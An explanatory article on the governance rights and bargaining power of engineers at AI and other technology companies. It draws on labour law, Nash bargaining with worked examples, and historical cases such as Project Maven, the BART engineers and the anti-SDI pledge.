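# Bargaining power and governance rights of engineers who build powerful technologies

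## What engineers can decide inside a technology company

The governance rights of engineers are enforceable entitlements to take part in, block or review a company's decisions about the technology they build. "Engineers" here means the researchers, engineers and other technical staff who design and build a technology, but not the executives who direct them or the contractors and data labellers who work on the same product. Discussion of these rights draws on labour law, company law and an older argument about what engineers owe the public. Since the late 2010s, much of it has concerned AI companies, especially frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. Their engineers have rare skills that rivals pay heavily for, and some have publicly objected more than once to what their employers do with their work.

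### Who decides

Shareholders elect a company's directors. The directors appoint the chief executive and supervise the business. The chief executive and the managers below decide nearly everything else, including what to build, when to release it, whom to sell it to and on what terms. For example, when a defence ministry wants to rent a company's AI models, executives negotiate the contract. The directors may review it if it is large or likely to embarrass them, but the shareholders will almost certainly not vote on it.

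Governments influence technology companies from outside, both as regulators and as customers. Legislators and regulators forbid some uses of a technology and attach conditions to others. Government departments that spend enough can negotiate over what a product will and won't do. These roles can conflict. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) uses international political economy theory to argue that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, because the companies' technology adds to national power. If so, engineers who object to how a government uses a model may wait a long time for that government to prohibit the use.

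Engineers decide a great deal about how the technology works. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, says that even fairly new staff at AI labs immediately influence which features come first and how the company tests a new model. But managers have delegated these decisions and can take them back. A manager who asks an engineer to design a safety test may read the results and release the model anyway. Although the commentary is generally optimistic about the power of technical staff, it acknowledges that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control that money.

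### What the employment contract hands over

An engineer who takes a job agrees to do the work the employer assigns, within a broad job description. Under American and British law, the employer owns the copyright in code that an employee writes as part of the job unless they have agreed otherwise, and contracts usually assign inventions to the employer too. An engineer who resigns over a military contract therefore leaves the code and the trained model behind, and the company can keep selling both. Nearly all American states also follow the rule of employment at will, which lets an employer dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, and the law seldom protects employees because they disapprove of a customer.

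In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon gave the classic explanation of why anyone would sign an open-ended employment contract. An employer usually doesn't know yet which tasks will be worth doing, so instead of paying a fixed price for one specific task, it pays a wage for the right to choose later from a range of tasks the worker has accepted in advance. The worker will agree if she doesn't much mind which of those tasks the employer chooses, or if the wage makes up for the risk of an unwelcome one.

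General-purpose AI complicates this bargain. The same model can draft a shopping list and sort intelligence reports, and the engineer who trained it may have joined the company years before it chose its customers. She has accepted an enormous range of uses, perhaps without thinking about it. Simon's theory allows her to ask for a narrower range. She could accept lower pay in return for a clause that excludes weapons work, or demand the clause without a pay cut if the company needs her badly enough. Such clauses are rare, even though high salaries are common.

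### Influence and rights

Employees can influence a company's decisions without having any formal right to do so. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. An essay in IPS Journal recounts that they circulated an open letter, asked executives awkward questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. The campaign was effective, but Google's managers would have broken no rule by renewing.

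The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is in a different position. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval for its decisions on safety and security, and the Foundation can stop a model's release. This is a governance right because managers who released the model anyway would be exceeding their authority, whatever they thought of the Foundation's reasons. However, the right belongs to the nonprofit's directors, and OpenAI's engineers have no equivalent.

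Influence can serve engineers as well as a formal right. A right may go unused for years, and the Maven campaigners got what they wanted without one. But influence has to be won again each time. The 2018 success gave Google employees no right they could invoke later, so in April 2026 more than 600 of them had to write another letter, asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon.

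The rights that employees might hold over a company's decisions form a rough ladder, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Right | What the company must do | What the company may still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Tell employees about a decision, or about the facts behind it | Decide as it likes |
| To be consulted | Hear employees before it decides, and consider what they say | Reject their advice |
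| To refuse | Let an individual decline a project without punishment | Give the work to someone else |
| To bargain | Negotiate in good faith with the employees' representatives | Hold out for its own terms |
| To vote | Count employees' votes on the decision, or on who makes it | Outvote them |
| To veto | Obtain employees' consent | Drop the plan or offer a different one |

The order is only approximate. A right of refusal protects one person's conscience but may not affect the project if a colleague is willing to take over, so it matters far more when the person refusing is hard to replace. A vote can also carry less power than it seems to. One employee on a board of ten will hear things early and be able to make their case, but will lose whenever the other nine disagree with them. A veto is powerful, but its holder can only stop a release and cannot make the company build something safer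 instead.

The other rights depend on the right to information, because engineers cannot refuse to support a use they have never heard of. The problem is especially serious with classified contracts, since an engineer without a security clearance cannot check what a customer does with the model on a closed network. That may be why the Google employees asked for a complete ban on classified work, which they might be able to verify, instead of a promise about particular uses. They wrote that rejecting all such work was the only way to be sure.

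### Exit and voice

The usual terms for how dissatisfied members of an organisation can respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which calls leaving "exit" and trying to change the organisation from within "voice". Most of the ladder consists of voice that the employer has a duty to hear. Refusal is a kind of partial exit, because the engineer leaves the project but keeps the job.

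Exit and voice can strengthen each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily leave and the company would suffer. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, although they had no vote on who ran the company. Altman was back within days. Exit can also weaken voice, as Hirschman pointed out, because the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, and those who stay complain less.

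Engineers who leave a technology company often found a competitor. A Brookings commentary traces this pattern from the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor to the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic. Such founders gain the power to decide how their company uses its technology, but they gain it by becoming executives, and the engineers they hire start with ordinary employment contracts. At the original company, the commentary notes, others replace those who resign, "often with similar ideas".

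### Two meanings of accountability

People who want engineers to have more say often appeal to accountability, a word with two easily confused meanings. Engineers may hold their company to account by asking for its reasons, comparing its public promises with what they see at work, and imposing some consequence when the two don't match. Engineers may also be accountable themselves to a court, a professional body or the public for what they have built. A structural engineer who signs off an unsafe bridge can lose the licence to practise, but no comparable licence exists for training an AI model.

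Each kind of accountability creates problems without the other. It seems unfair to blame an engineer for a use that she could neither foresee nor refuse. But an engineer who can block a product and answers to nobody has acquired some of the unchecked power that she objected to in the executives. Reis adds to this concern by arguing that engineers' own values find their way into the systems they design, which makes engineers political actors with a part in how states and companies use AI against one another. Anyone who accepts this argument has reason both to listen to engineers and to oversee them.

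The IPS Journal essay's main argument is that the people who build AI can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. This is a good argument for informing and consulting engineers, but a weaker one for giving them a veto. An engineer may know better than anyone how a targeting system fails and still have no special authority to decide whether a country should have one.

### Who owns and runs the three labs

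Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns, and has no outside shareholders of its own. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running it in August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors the remaining 47%.

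Anthropic, which completed its public offering in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and other employees get special shares with votes on only a few matters.

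OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how the directors strike the required balance, but gives employees as such no such right. Staff at the two labs also did not elect the members of the bodies that oversee management. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the four serving members of Anthropic's trust in October 2026: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, has the technical background that engineers might want in a representative, but the OpenAI Foundation, not the staff, put him on its board and safety committee.

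### A strong position and few rights

By the usual measures, these engineers should be able to ask for more. Brookings quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though that number had since grown. It puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. The guess is anecdotal and was relayed by an investor who thinks technical staff are the people to watch. Still, the high pay suggests that companies cannot easily replace these researchers.

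Engineers' formal rights over the use of what they build have lagged far behind their pay. In American professional and technical services, the sector where one would expect to find these engineers, union membership is 1.3%, against 6% for the private sector as a whole, according to IPS Journal. Google DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise only in 2026, partly out of concern about military customers. In the Brookings commentary, employee board seats and works councils, which are elected staff bodies that management must consult, appear only as things for the reader to imagine. Reis even finds some evidence that AI workers have resisted military work less in recent years, while demand for their skills was rising.

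## Bargaining power and where it comes from

Engineers can easily have high pay and weak governance rights. To get a raise, an engineer needs her managers to worry about losing her. If she wants them to turn down a customer, that worry must outweigh their desire for the customer's money, which is usually far more than the amount of a raise.

Bargaining power is the ability to get the other side to accept an agreement on one's own terms. It depends on how much each side can make the other lose if they fail to agree, and on how well each can bear its own losses. Each side's fallback is what it gets if the talks fail. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis apply this account of bargaining power to strikes in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*. A union tries to cost the employer sales while keeping its members' lost wages low, and the employer tries to do the reverse by stockpiling goods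 or bringing in replacements. An engineer who threatens to resign is in the same position as the union, on a smaller scale.

### The Nash bargaining solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, introduced the standard way to work out where such a bargain should end. Nash set four conditions for a reasonable settlement. It should leave no gain unclaimed, and it should treat two sides in identical positions identically. It should also stay the same if one side's satisfaction is measured on a different scale, or if options the two sides would not have chosen are removed. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions: choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

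For a bargain over pay, let V be what the engineer's work brings in, a what she could earn elsewhere, and b what the company would keep if she left. Her pay, w, is then the number that maximises

(w − a) × (V − w − b).

If both sides care only about money and value every dollar alike, the engineer gets w = a + ½(V − a − b), which is her fallback, a, plus half the surplus. The surplus, V − a − b, is what the two sides gain by agreeing instead of parting.

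Suppose an engineer's work brings her company $10m a year before it pays her. A rival would pay her $3m. If she left, the company would hire a less capable replacement and keep $6m after paying them. Her staying therefore creates a surplus of $1m (10 − 3 − 6). If they split it evenly, she earns $3.5m and the company keeps $6.5m, only $0.5m more than it would keep without her.

A company may get more than half of the surplus if it can wait longer than she can or knows more about what rivals are offering. If it took three-quarters, she would earn $3.25m and her departure would cost it $0.75m.

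### From pay to the use of the work

Now suppose she objects to a contract that adds $200m to the company's profit that year, and says she will leave unless managers drop it. They would be giving up $200m to save $0.5m, so her threat won't persuade them. The same threat won her half a million dollars more than a rival would pay, but it gives her no leverage over how the company uses her work.

She would have more bargaining power if she acted with colleagues. If 400 engineers like her left, the company would lose $200m, as much as the contract is worth. The number of engineers needed also depends heavily on replaceability, or how fully the company can make up for the loss of someone who leaves. If it could replace nobody that year, and had already fixed everyone's pay at $3.5m, each departure would cost it the full $6.5m, and 31 departures would be enough to match the value of the contract.

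| Situation | What the company keeps if she leaves | Her pay | What her departure costs the company | Departures that match a $200m contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can hire a replacement | $6m | $3.5m | $0.5m | 400 |
| It can, but she also takes $2m of business to a rival | $4m | $4.5m | $1.5m | 134 |
| It can replace nobody this year, and pay is already fixed | $0 | $3.5m | $6.5m | 31 |
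| It can replace nobody this year, and pay is open to negotiation | $0 | $6.5m | $3.5m | 58 |

In the bottom row, engineers who knew that nobody could replace them would ask for more money, and on an even split they would get $6.5m each. The company would then lose less when one of them left, so it would take 58 departures instead of 31 to match the contract. Their higher pay would therefore take away some of their leverage over the contract.

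Scarcity also lowers the total cost of a protest to the protesters. Each engineer gives up $0.5m a year by moving to a rival that pays $3m. The 400 replaceable engineers would together lose $200m, the same amount they would cost the company. The 31 irreplaceable ones would lose $15.5m and cost the company slightly more than $200m.

Real losses don't add up this neatly. If a whole team leaves at once, nobody is left to train their replacements, and the damage may be much greater than if they had left one at a time. But a company rarely stays unable to hire for long, and a contract may be worth more than its first year's profit if it leads to others. The exact thresholds matter less than how far a single engineer is from reaching any of them.

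### Free riders

Finding 31 people willing to resign is hard, and finding 400 is much harder, because of the free-rider problem. If the company drops the contract, every engineer who disliked it benefits, including those who kept quiet, but only those who threatened to leave risked their jobs. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that large groups often fail for this reason to pursue an interest that all their members share.

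In the example, leaving costs an engineer $0.5m. Suppose she thinks her departure has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the decision. If she weighs only her own costs and benefits, she should leave only if ending the contract is worth at least $50m to her, and hardly anyone values it that much.

People don't always reason like this, which helps organisers. Some engineers couldn't bear to work on a weapon, whatever their colleagues did. Organisers can also ask for pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed, so that nobody resigns alone. But signing a pledge is easy, and managers may doubt that the signatories would resign.

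### Buying off a dispute

Managers who take a threat seriously can still avoid giving in by offering money. If 400 engineers are ready to leave over the $200m contract, a bonus of $100,000 each would cost the company $40m. If they accepted it, the company would keep the contract and most of the profit. It may not have to pay all of them. The threat works only if about 400 people carry it out, so managers could offer larger sums to the few who are hardest to replace and leave the rest too weak to win. The payments also make the next protest harder, because anyone who has accepted one has more to lose by leaving.

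*AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely's 2026 article on organising at AI companies, describes a dispute at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and in 2017 they tried to break away. Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff instead of offering independence, and they stayed. They may have had other reasons for staying, such as access to Google's computers. Lovely also thinks that generous pay and benefits have largely kept unions out of the big technology companies.

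High pay doesn't always keep researchers from leaving. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite a recruitment package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. The departure may have had nothing to do with how Meta uses its technology, but it suggests that a company can't count on buying off someone who is already rich and could work almost anywhere.

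### Belfield's analysis of 2020

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used similar reasoning to explain why AI researchers had won some of their disputes despite having almost no unions. It followed several years of open letters, boycotts and walkouts, including the campaign against Project Maven. The paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that they therefore "individually have a lot of power". Judging by the numbers above, individual researchers have that power over their pay but seldom over a large contract, unless they are among the very few whose departure would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

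Belfield looked at AI researchers partly as an epistemic community, a term from political science for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. His examples include the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such experts tend to persuade people when an issue is prominent but uncertain, and when they can reach decision-makers early, have respected data and are more united than their opponents. He thought AI researchers had most of these advantages, but expected their influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political.

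Engineers can influence decisions through their expertise without threatening to resign, so expertise is a useful addition to the bargaining model. A manager may change a plan because an engineer has shown that it won't work. Expertise helps less when the two sides agree about the facts but disagree about whether a customer is acceptable.

In an appendix he also described employees as veto players, meaning actors who must agree before the status quo can change. In 2020 few prominent American AI organisations researched autonomous weapons for their government. The government and many managers wanted wider military collaboration, but a large group of employees turned out to be a third veto player, which the other two seem not to have expected.

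This was a fair description of Google in 2018, but it overstates what employees can block. Staff at one company can withhold only that company's help, so they can block a project only if nobody else can do the work. According to Lovely, Palantir took over Maven when Google withdrew, and in 2026 the Pentagon obtained AI for classified work from Google, OpenAI and five other companies although many employees had objected.

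Belfield assessed bargaining power using five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who wrote about unions in general in 2010. They thought outsourcing and global competition had badly weakened unions in rich countries, since an employer could move a striker's job abroad even if the striker did it better. Belfield judged AI staff to be in a much stronger position.

| Factor | What helps workers | Belief about AI staff in 2020 |
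|---|---|---|
| The product | The employer can't stockpile it | Favourable: services need constant upkeep, and consumer companies depend on public goodwill |
| The structure of bargaining | A large union faces a small employer | Unfavourable: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements |
| The technology of production | The work takes many people or rare skills | Favourable: the companies can't run on a skeleton crew |
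| Economic conditions | Demand is high and replacements are few | Favourable, though more graduates were on the way |
| Commitment to collective action | Few workers defect | Fairly favourable, though newcomers might be less united |

He thought the future would depend mainly on whether the supply of talent caught up with demand and whether the community stayed cohesive.

### Products, employers and rare skills since 2020

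A trained AI model is like a stockpile, because a company can keep selling it even if the researchers who made it walk out. But it goes out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 19 notable models from OpenAI and 12 from Google in 2025, so a lab that stopped work for several months would probably fall behind. Researchers therefore have much more leverage over the next model than over the one already on sale, which may be the one the defence ministry wants.

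Employers still have the structural advantage in bargaining. Most engineers at frontier labs have no union, and the companies they face have become large enough to outlast almost any strike. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI salaries, puts the planned capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at more than $700 billion for 2026, over 70% more than the year before.

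The same spending, however, makes a few engineers more valuable. A mistake in a large training run can waste tens of millions of yuan within days, so a salary of a few million looks cheap for someone who can prevent it. 宁明亮Seerning argues that employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, much as in the second row of the table of departures. On this view, engineers earn the extra pay for working on the industry's current bottleneck. If the bottleneck moves or employers run short of cash, the same engineer will earn less, even with unchanged skills.

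Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says companies are paying for a "recipe" that includes the size of the model, the mixture of data, the order of training and many tricks that researchers learn by failing. A headhunter quoted in the article estimates that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. This estimate is informal, like the worldwide guess of 100 that Brookings relayed, and headhunters gain when employers believe talent is scarce.

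A recipe can move with the person who knows it. When Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, he quickly improved ByteDance's work on models that handle images and video, and laid the basis for its popular video generator, Seedance. Losing a researcher to a competitor can therefore hurt a company more than losing one to retirement. But every such move also spreads the recipe to more people, which makes the researcher a little easier to replace.

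Belfield warned that workers would lose power if companies shifted from research to applying existing methods. Something like this may be happening in China. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says only about a dozen companies there can still afford heavy pre-training. With fewer potential employers, people who specialise in it should have worse alternatives to their current jobs. So far the best of them are still doing well, with annual packages of up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8m). Of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main research team in a year, roughly 30 went to Tencent.

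### Is talent still scarce?

AI companies pay exceptionally well. Belfield cites a 2018 newspaper report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Kabir puts Anthropic's average cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026 at $106,920 a month, or nearly $1.3m a year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5m across about 4,000 employees in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts that average at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public, and the total at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue.

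These averages cover all employees, not just engineers, and a few huge awards may pull them up. They also depend on what investors think the shares are worth. Even so, they fit a real shortage, which Brookings attributes partly to the many jobs that require a doctorate, a degree that takes years to earn. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of the rewards for AI skills, adds that many companies hire from outside when a need arises instead of training their own staff, which leaves them short of workers when the market tightens.

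The supply of AI workers has grown, as Belfield predicted. In every country that Stanford HAI tracked, the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills or jobs rose by at least 75% between 2019 and 2025. It also counted about 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, although their net migration into the country had fallen by more than 90% since 2022. A company can choose from a very large pool when it needs someone to add an AI feature to an app, but not when it needs someone to run its next big training run.

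Demand has kept pace at the top of the market and in much of the rest. AI skills appeared in 13.2% of American job advertisements in the information sector in 2025, up from 7.8% a year earlier. Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, including over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

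Ordinary software developers have less bargaining power. Stanford HAI found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from 2024. A third of the organisations it covered expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, with software engineering among the areas where they expected the largest cuts. Large-scale losses had not yet appeared in overall employment figures. Jobs on AI teams are not secure either. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division while still recruiting for its most ambitious research group.

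This split makes a protest harder to organise. The researchers who could hurt the company most are too few to speak for the staff. There are enough developers to do so, but they have more reason to fear for their jobs.

### Is the community still cohesive?

Belfield cited a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. The survey is too small to establish the exact difference, but it fits his picture of AI as a field whose members knew one another from the same few conferences and broadly agreed about their responsibilities. He worried that a larger generation of newcomers might not share those habits.

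Anthropic's managers seem to have a similar worry about money. Fore reports that interviewers there have been asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted to having said they wouldn't be happy, which is probably a common answer. Wealth can also make dissent easier for an engineer who wants to resign, since with several million dollars in the bank she can afford to.

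Turnover may be a bigger obstacle. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures quoted by 宁明亮Seerning, so it ended the year with almost as many as before, though perhaps with less experience among them. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. People who have worked together for a few months may find it hard to judge which colleagues would resign with them, which gives each more reason to wait for somebody else to go first.

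## Refusing a project and resigning

An engineer who objects to a project can ask for different work or resign on her own, with or without saying why. If enough colleagues share her objection, they can threaten to leave together.

| Action | What the engineer risks | What the company loses | Who learns the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an assignment | Her manager's goodwill, perhaps her job | The time it takes to reassign the work | Her manager and team |
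| Resigning quietly | Her pay, and shares the company has promised but not yet handed over | Her skills | Perhaps nobody |
| Resigning in public | The same, and possibly some future employers | Her skills and some of its reputation | Colleagues, customers and lawmakers |
| Threatening to leave together | Little, unless the company calls the bluff | Possibly the whole business | Everyone who deals with the company |

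Most refusals are probably of the first kind, though nobody outside the companies can count them. A manager who values an engineer has good reason to move her quietly to another team, which costs much less than replacing her. But the project then loses a critic, the drawback of exit that Hirschman pointed out.

### What protects someone who refuses

Under employment at will, an American company can usually dismiss an engineer for declining an assignment. Courts in most states make an exception if the dismissal violates a clear public policy, for example if the company fired her for refusing to break the law. This protects an engineer who refuses to falsify a safety test, but not one who refuses to work on a lawful contract she thinks is wrong. British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal once they have worked for their employer long enough, but refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction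 is usually a fair ground for dismissal.

Doctors and nurses have stronger protection when they refuse to take part in a few procedures. Since 1973, the Church Amendments have forbidden American hospitals that receive certain federal funds from punishing staff who refuse, on moral or religious grounds, to help with an abortion or sterilisation. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to take part in an abortion against their conscience, except to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

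Lawmakers could write these clauses because it is fairly clear what an abortion is and who takes part in one. Even so, the UK Supreme Court had to decide in 2014 whether two Glasgow midwives could refuse to supervise staff who cared for abortion patients. It ruled that they couldn't, because the Act covered only people with a hands-on role. An engineer who trained a general-purpose model is much further from a military customer's use of it than the midwives were from those patients, so a conscience clause for AI would have to define which work counts as taking part. Google DeepMind's British staff have demanded a right of refusal in their union campaign.

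Engineers' codes of ethics impose duties on engineers but not on their employers. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put public safety first. If an employer overrules them in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The IEEE, an international society for electrical and electronics engineers, requires members to disclose dangers to the public promptly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) expects computing professionals to report risks, and to consider whistleblowing if their leaders do nothing. The ACM can expel members who break its code, but it has no power over a company that fires a member for following the code. Most AI engineers can do their jobs without belonging to any of these societies.

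### The BART engineers

Three engineers at BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, lost their jobs in 1972 for doing what the NSPE code required. Unger reconstructed their case in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and newspaper articles.

BART had hired Westinghouse to build an automatic train control system for $26m. In 1969 Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, began sending his managers written warnings about the system. He predicted that when the whole network was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, sent similar memos, but got vague answers and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought that BART was supervising the installation and testing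 badly.

In late 1971 three BART engineers bypassed their managers and went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix gave the other directors a report on the problems and then told the press. The board backed management, by ten votes to two according to most accounts. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix, and in early March 1972 told the three engineers to resign or be fired. The engineers refused, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons.

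That October, three weeks after the first trains carried passengers, a fault in the control system sent a train past the end of Fremont station and injured several people. Investigators for the state legislature and a panel of distinguished engineers broadly confirmed the three men's concerns. But the legislature's report didn't mention the men, and Blankenzee alleged that BART officials were discouraging other employers from hiring him.

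The three sued for $885,000. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief supporting them, arguing that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise to protect public safety, so an employer that dismissed an engineer for keeping that promise would be breaking the contract. If the court had accepted the argument, engineers could have used their code of ethics as a defence. But BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers took it. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they had gone to Helix.

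Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, opposed testing a medicine with a high saccharin content on patients and resigned after the company took her off the project. In 1980, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes express public policy and so protect an employee, but it ruled against Pierce because it saw her dispute as a disagreement between doctors about an acceptable risk. A judge would see many disputes over AI safety in much the same way.

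In *Ethical professionals without support*, Anderson (1974) asked whether engineering societies could protect members who acted on their ethics, and judged that "the answer probably is no". Anderson had helped investigate the BART case for the Californian society of professional engineers. In 1978 an IEEE committee gave each of the three BART engineers an award and $750. A task force under Unger also developed procedures that year for disciplining IEEE members, according to ETHW's *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*.

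### The missile-defence pledge

University scientists who refused missile-defence money in the 1980s risked less than the BART engineers, since many had tenure and could apply for other grants. The money came from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. In a pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

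The pledge began at the University of Illinois and Cornell in the spring of 1985 and had reached more than 40 campuses by October, according to an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson (1985). After a year it had about 6,500 signatures, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. About 3,700 came from faculty members and 2,800 from graduate students, and the organisers had signed up 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

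James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, replied that the pledge would have no effect, because most signatories worked in fields the programme didn't need. A spokesman added that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals from universities in the first months of 1986 and could afford only 10%. Even one of the organisers, Lisbeth Gronlund, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

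But the signatories also wanted to deny the Pentagon the use of their names, because they thought it wanted prestigious universities involved partly to win votes in Congress. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, counted 21 Nobel laureates among the signatories. A less famous physicist could take the grant and do the research, but couldn't give the programme the same respectability.

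Congress repeatedly gave SDI less money than Reagan asked for, and the United States never built the shield he had described. The pledge may have contributed, but so did budget deficits, technical problems and the end of the Cold War. Some critics of the pledge also had doubts about SDI. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged great caution about pressing colleagues to join the pledge. Such pressure is a problem for any mass refusal, because organisers need nearly everyone to take part and some people will join only if pressed.

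### The replaceability argument

The 3,000 proposals illustrate an argument that engineers often use to justify staying on a project they dislike:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. They will do it equally well.
3. They will do it without delay.
4. My refusal therefore achieves nothing, and I have no reason to refuse.

The first premise is usually true of a single contract. Google's work on Project Maven went to Palantir, though *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) says it went to Amazon and Microsoft. In 2026, OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's negotiations collapsing.

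When an engineer resigns and the lab hires her replacement from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy to fill. This doesn't help an engineer who objects to one contract, but it matters to one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because she cares about the total number of people working in it.

Her effect on that total depends on how people and companies respond to pay. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay attracts s% more people to the work and makes companies hire d% fewer. If one engineer leaves the field for good, pay rises very slightly and the number of people employed falls by

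d ÷ (s + d).

If d is 1 and s is 4, as might be true of routine programming, the field ends up 0.2 of a worker smaller. If s is only 0.25, because the skill takes years to learn, the field ends up 0.8 of a worker smaller. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that someone with rare skills is much harder for the industry to replace than for any one company.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with the millions of dollars a year that labs pay some researchers. A replacement may also be just as skilled but less careful. Many safety researchers give this as their reason for staying, and some people apply the same reasoning to a whole company. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a note by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that staff there believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt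 they had to build the technology themselves. This may be a good reason to stay, but it contradicts the replaceability argument, because an engineer can't consistently believe both that she makes no difference and that the project would be more dangerous without her.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the job. A colleague can take over a routine task the same afternoon, but a lab may need months to replace a senior researcher, and longer before the replacement can do the same work. Even a short delay can matter if lawmakers are about to vote or a customer is choosing between suppliers.

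People who object to a project can also refuse to work with the institution on anything else. Belfield describes a 2018 boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, by 50 researchers who suspected that one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. They refused to collaborate with any part of the university, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. KAIST could have found other people to build the weapons, but it would have been harder to replace 50 outside collaborators in all its other research.

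Suppose, though, that all three premises are true and the refusal would change nothing. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong share responsibility for it, even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that one crew's absence would hardly have mattered. If that excused one crew, it would excuse every crew, and nobody who bombed the city would be responsible for its destruction.

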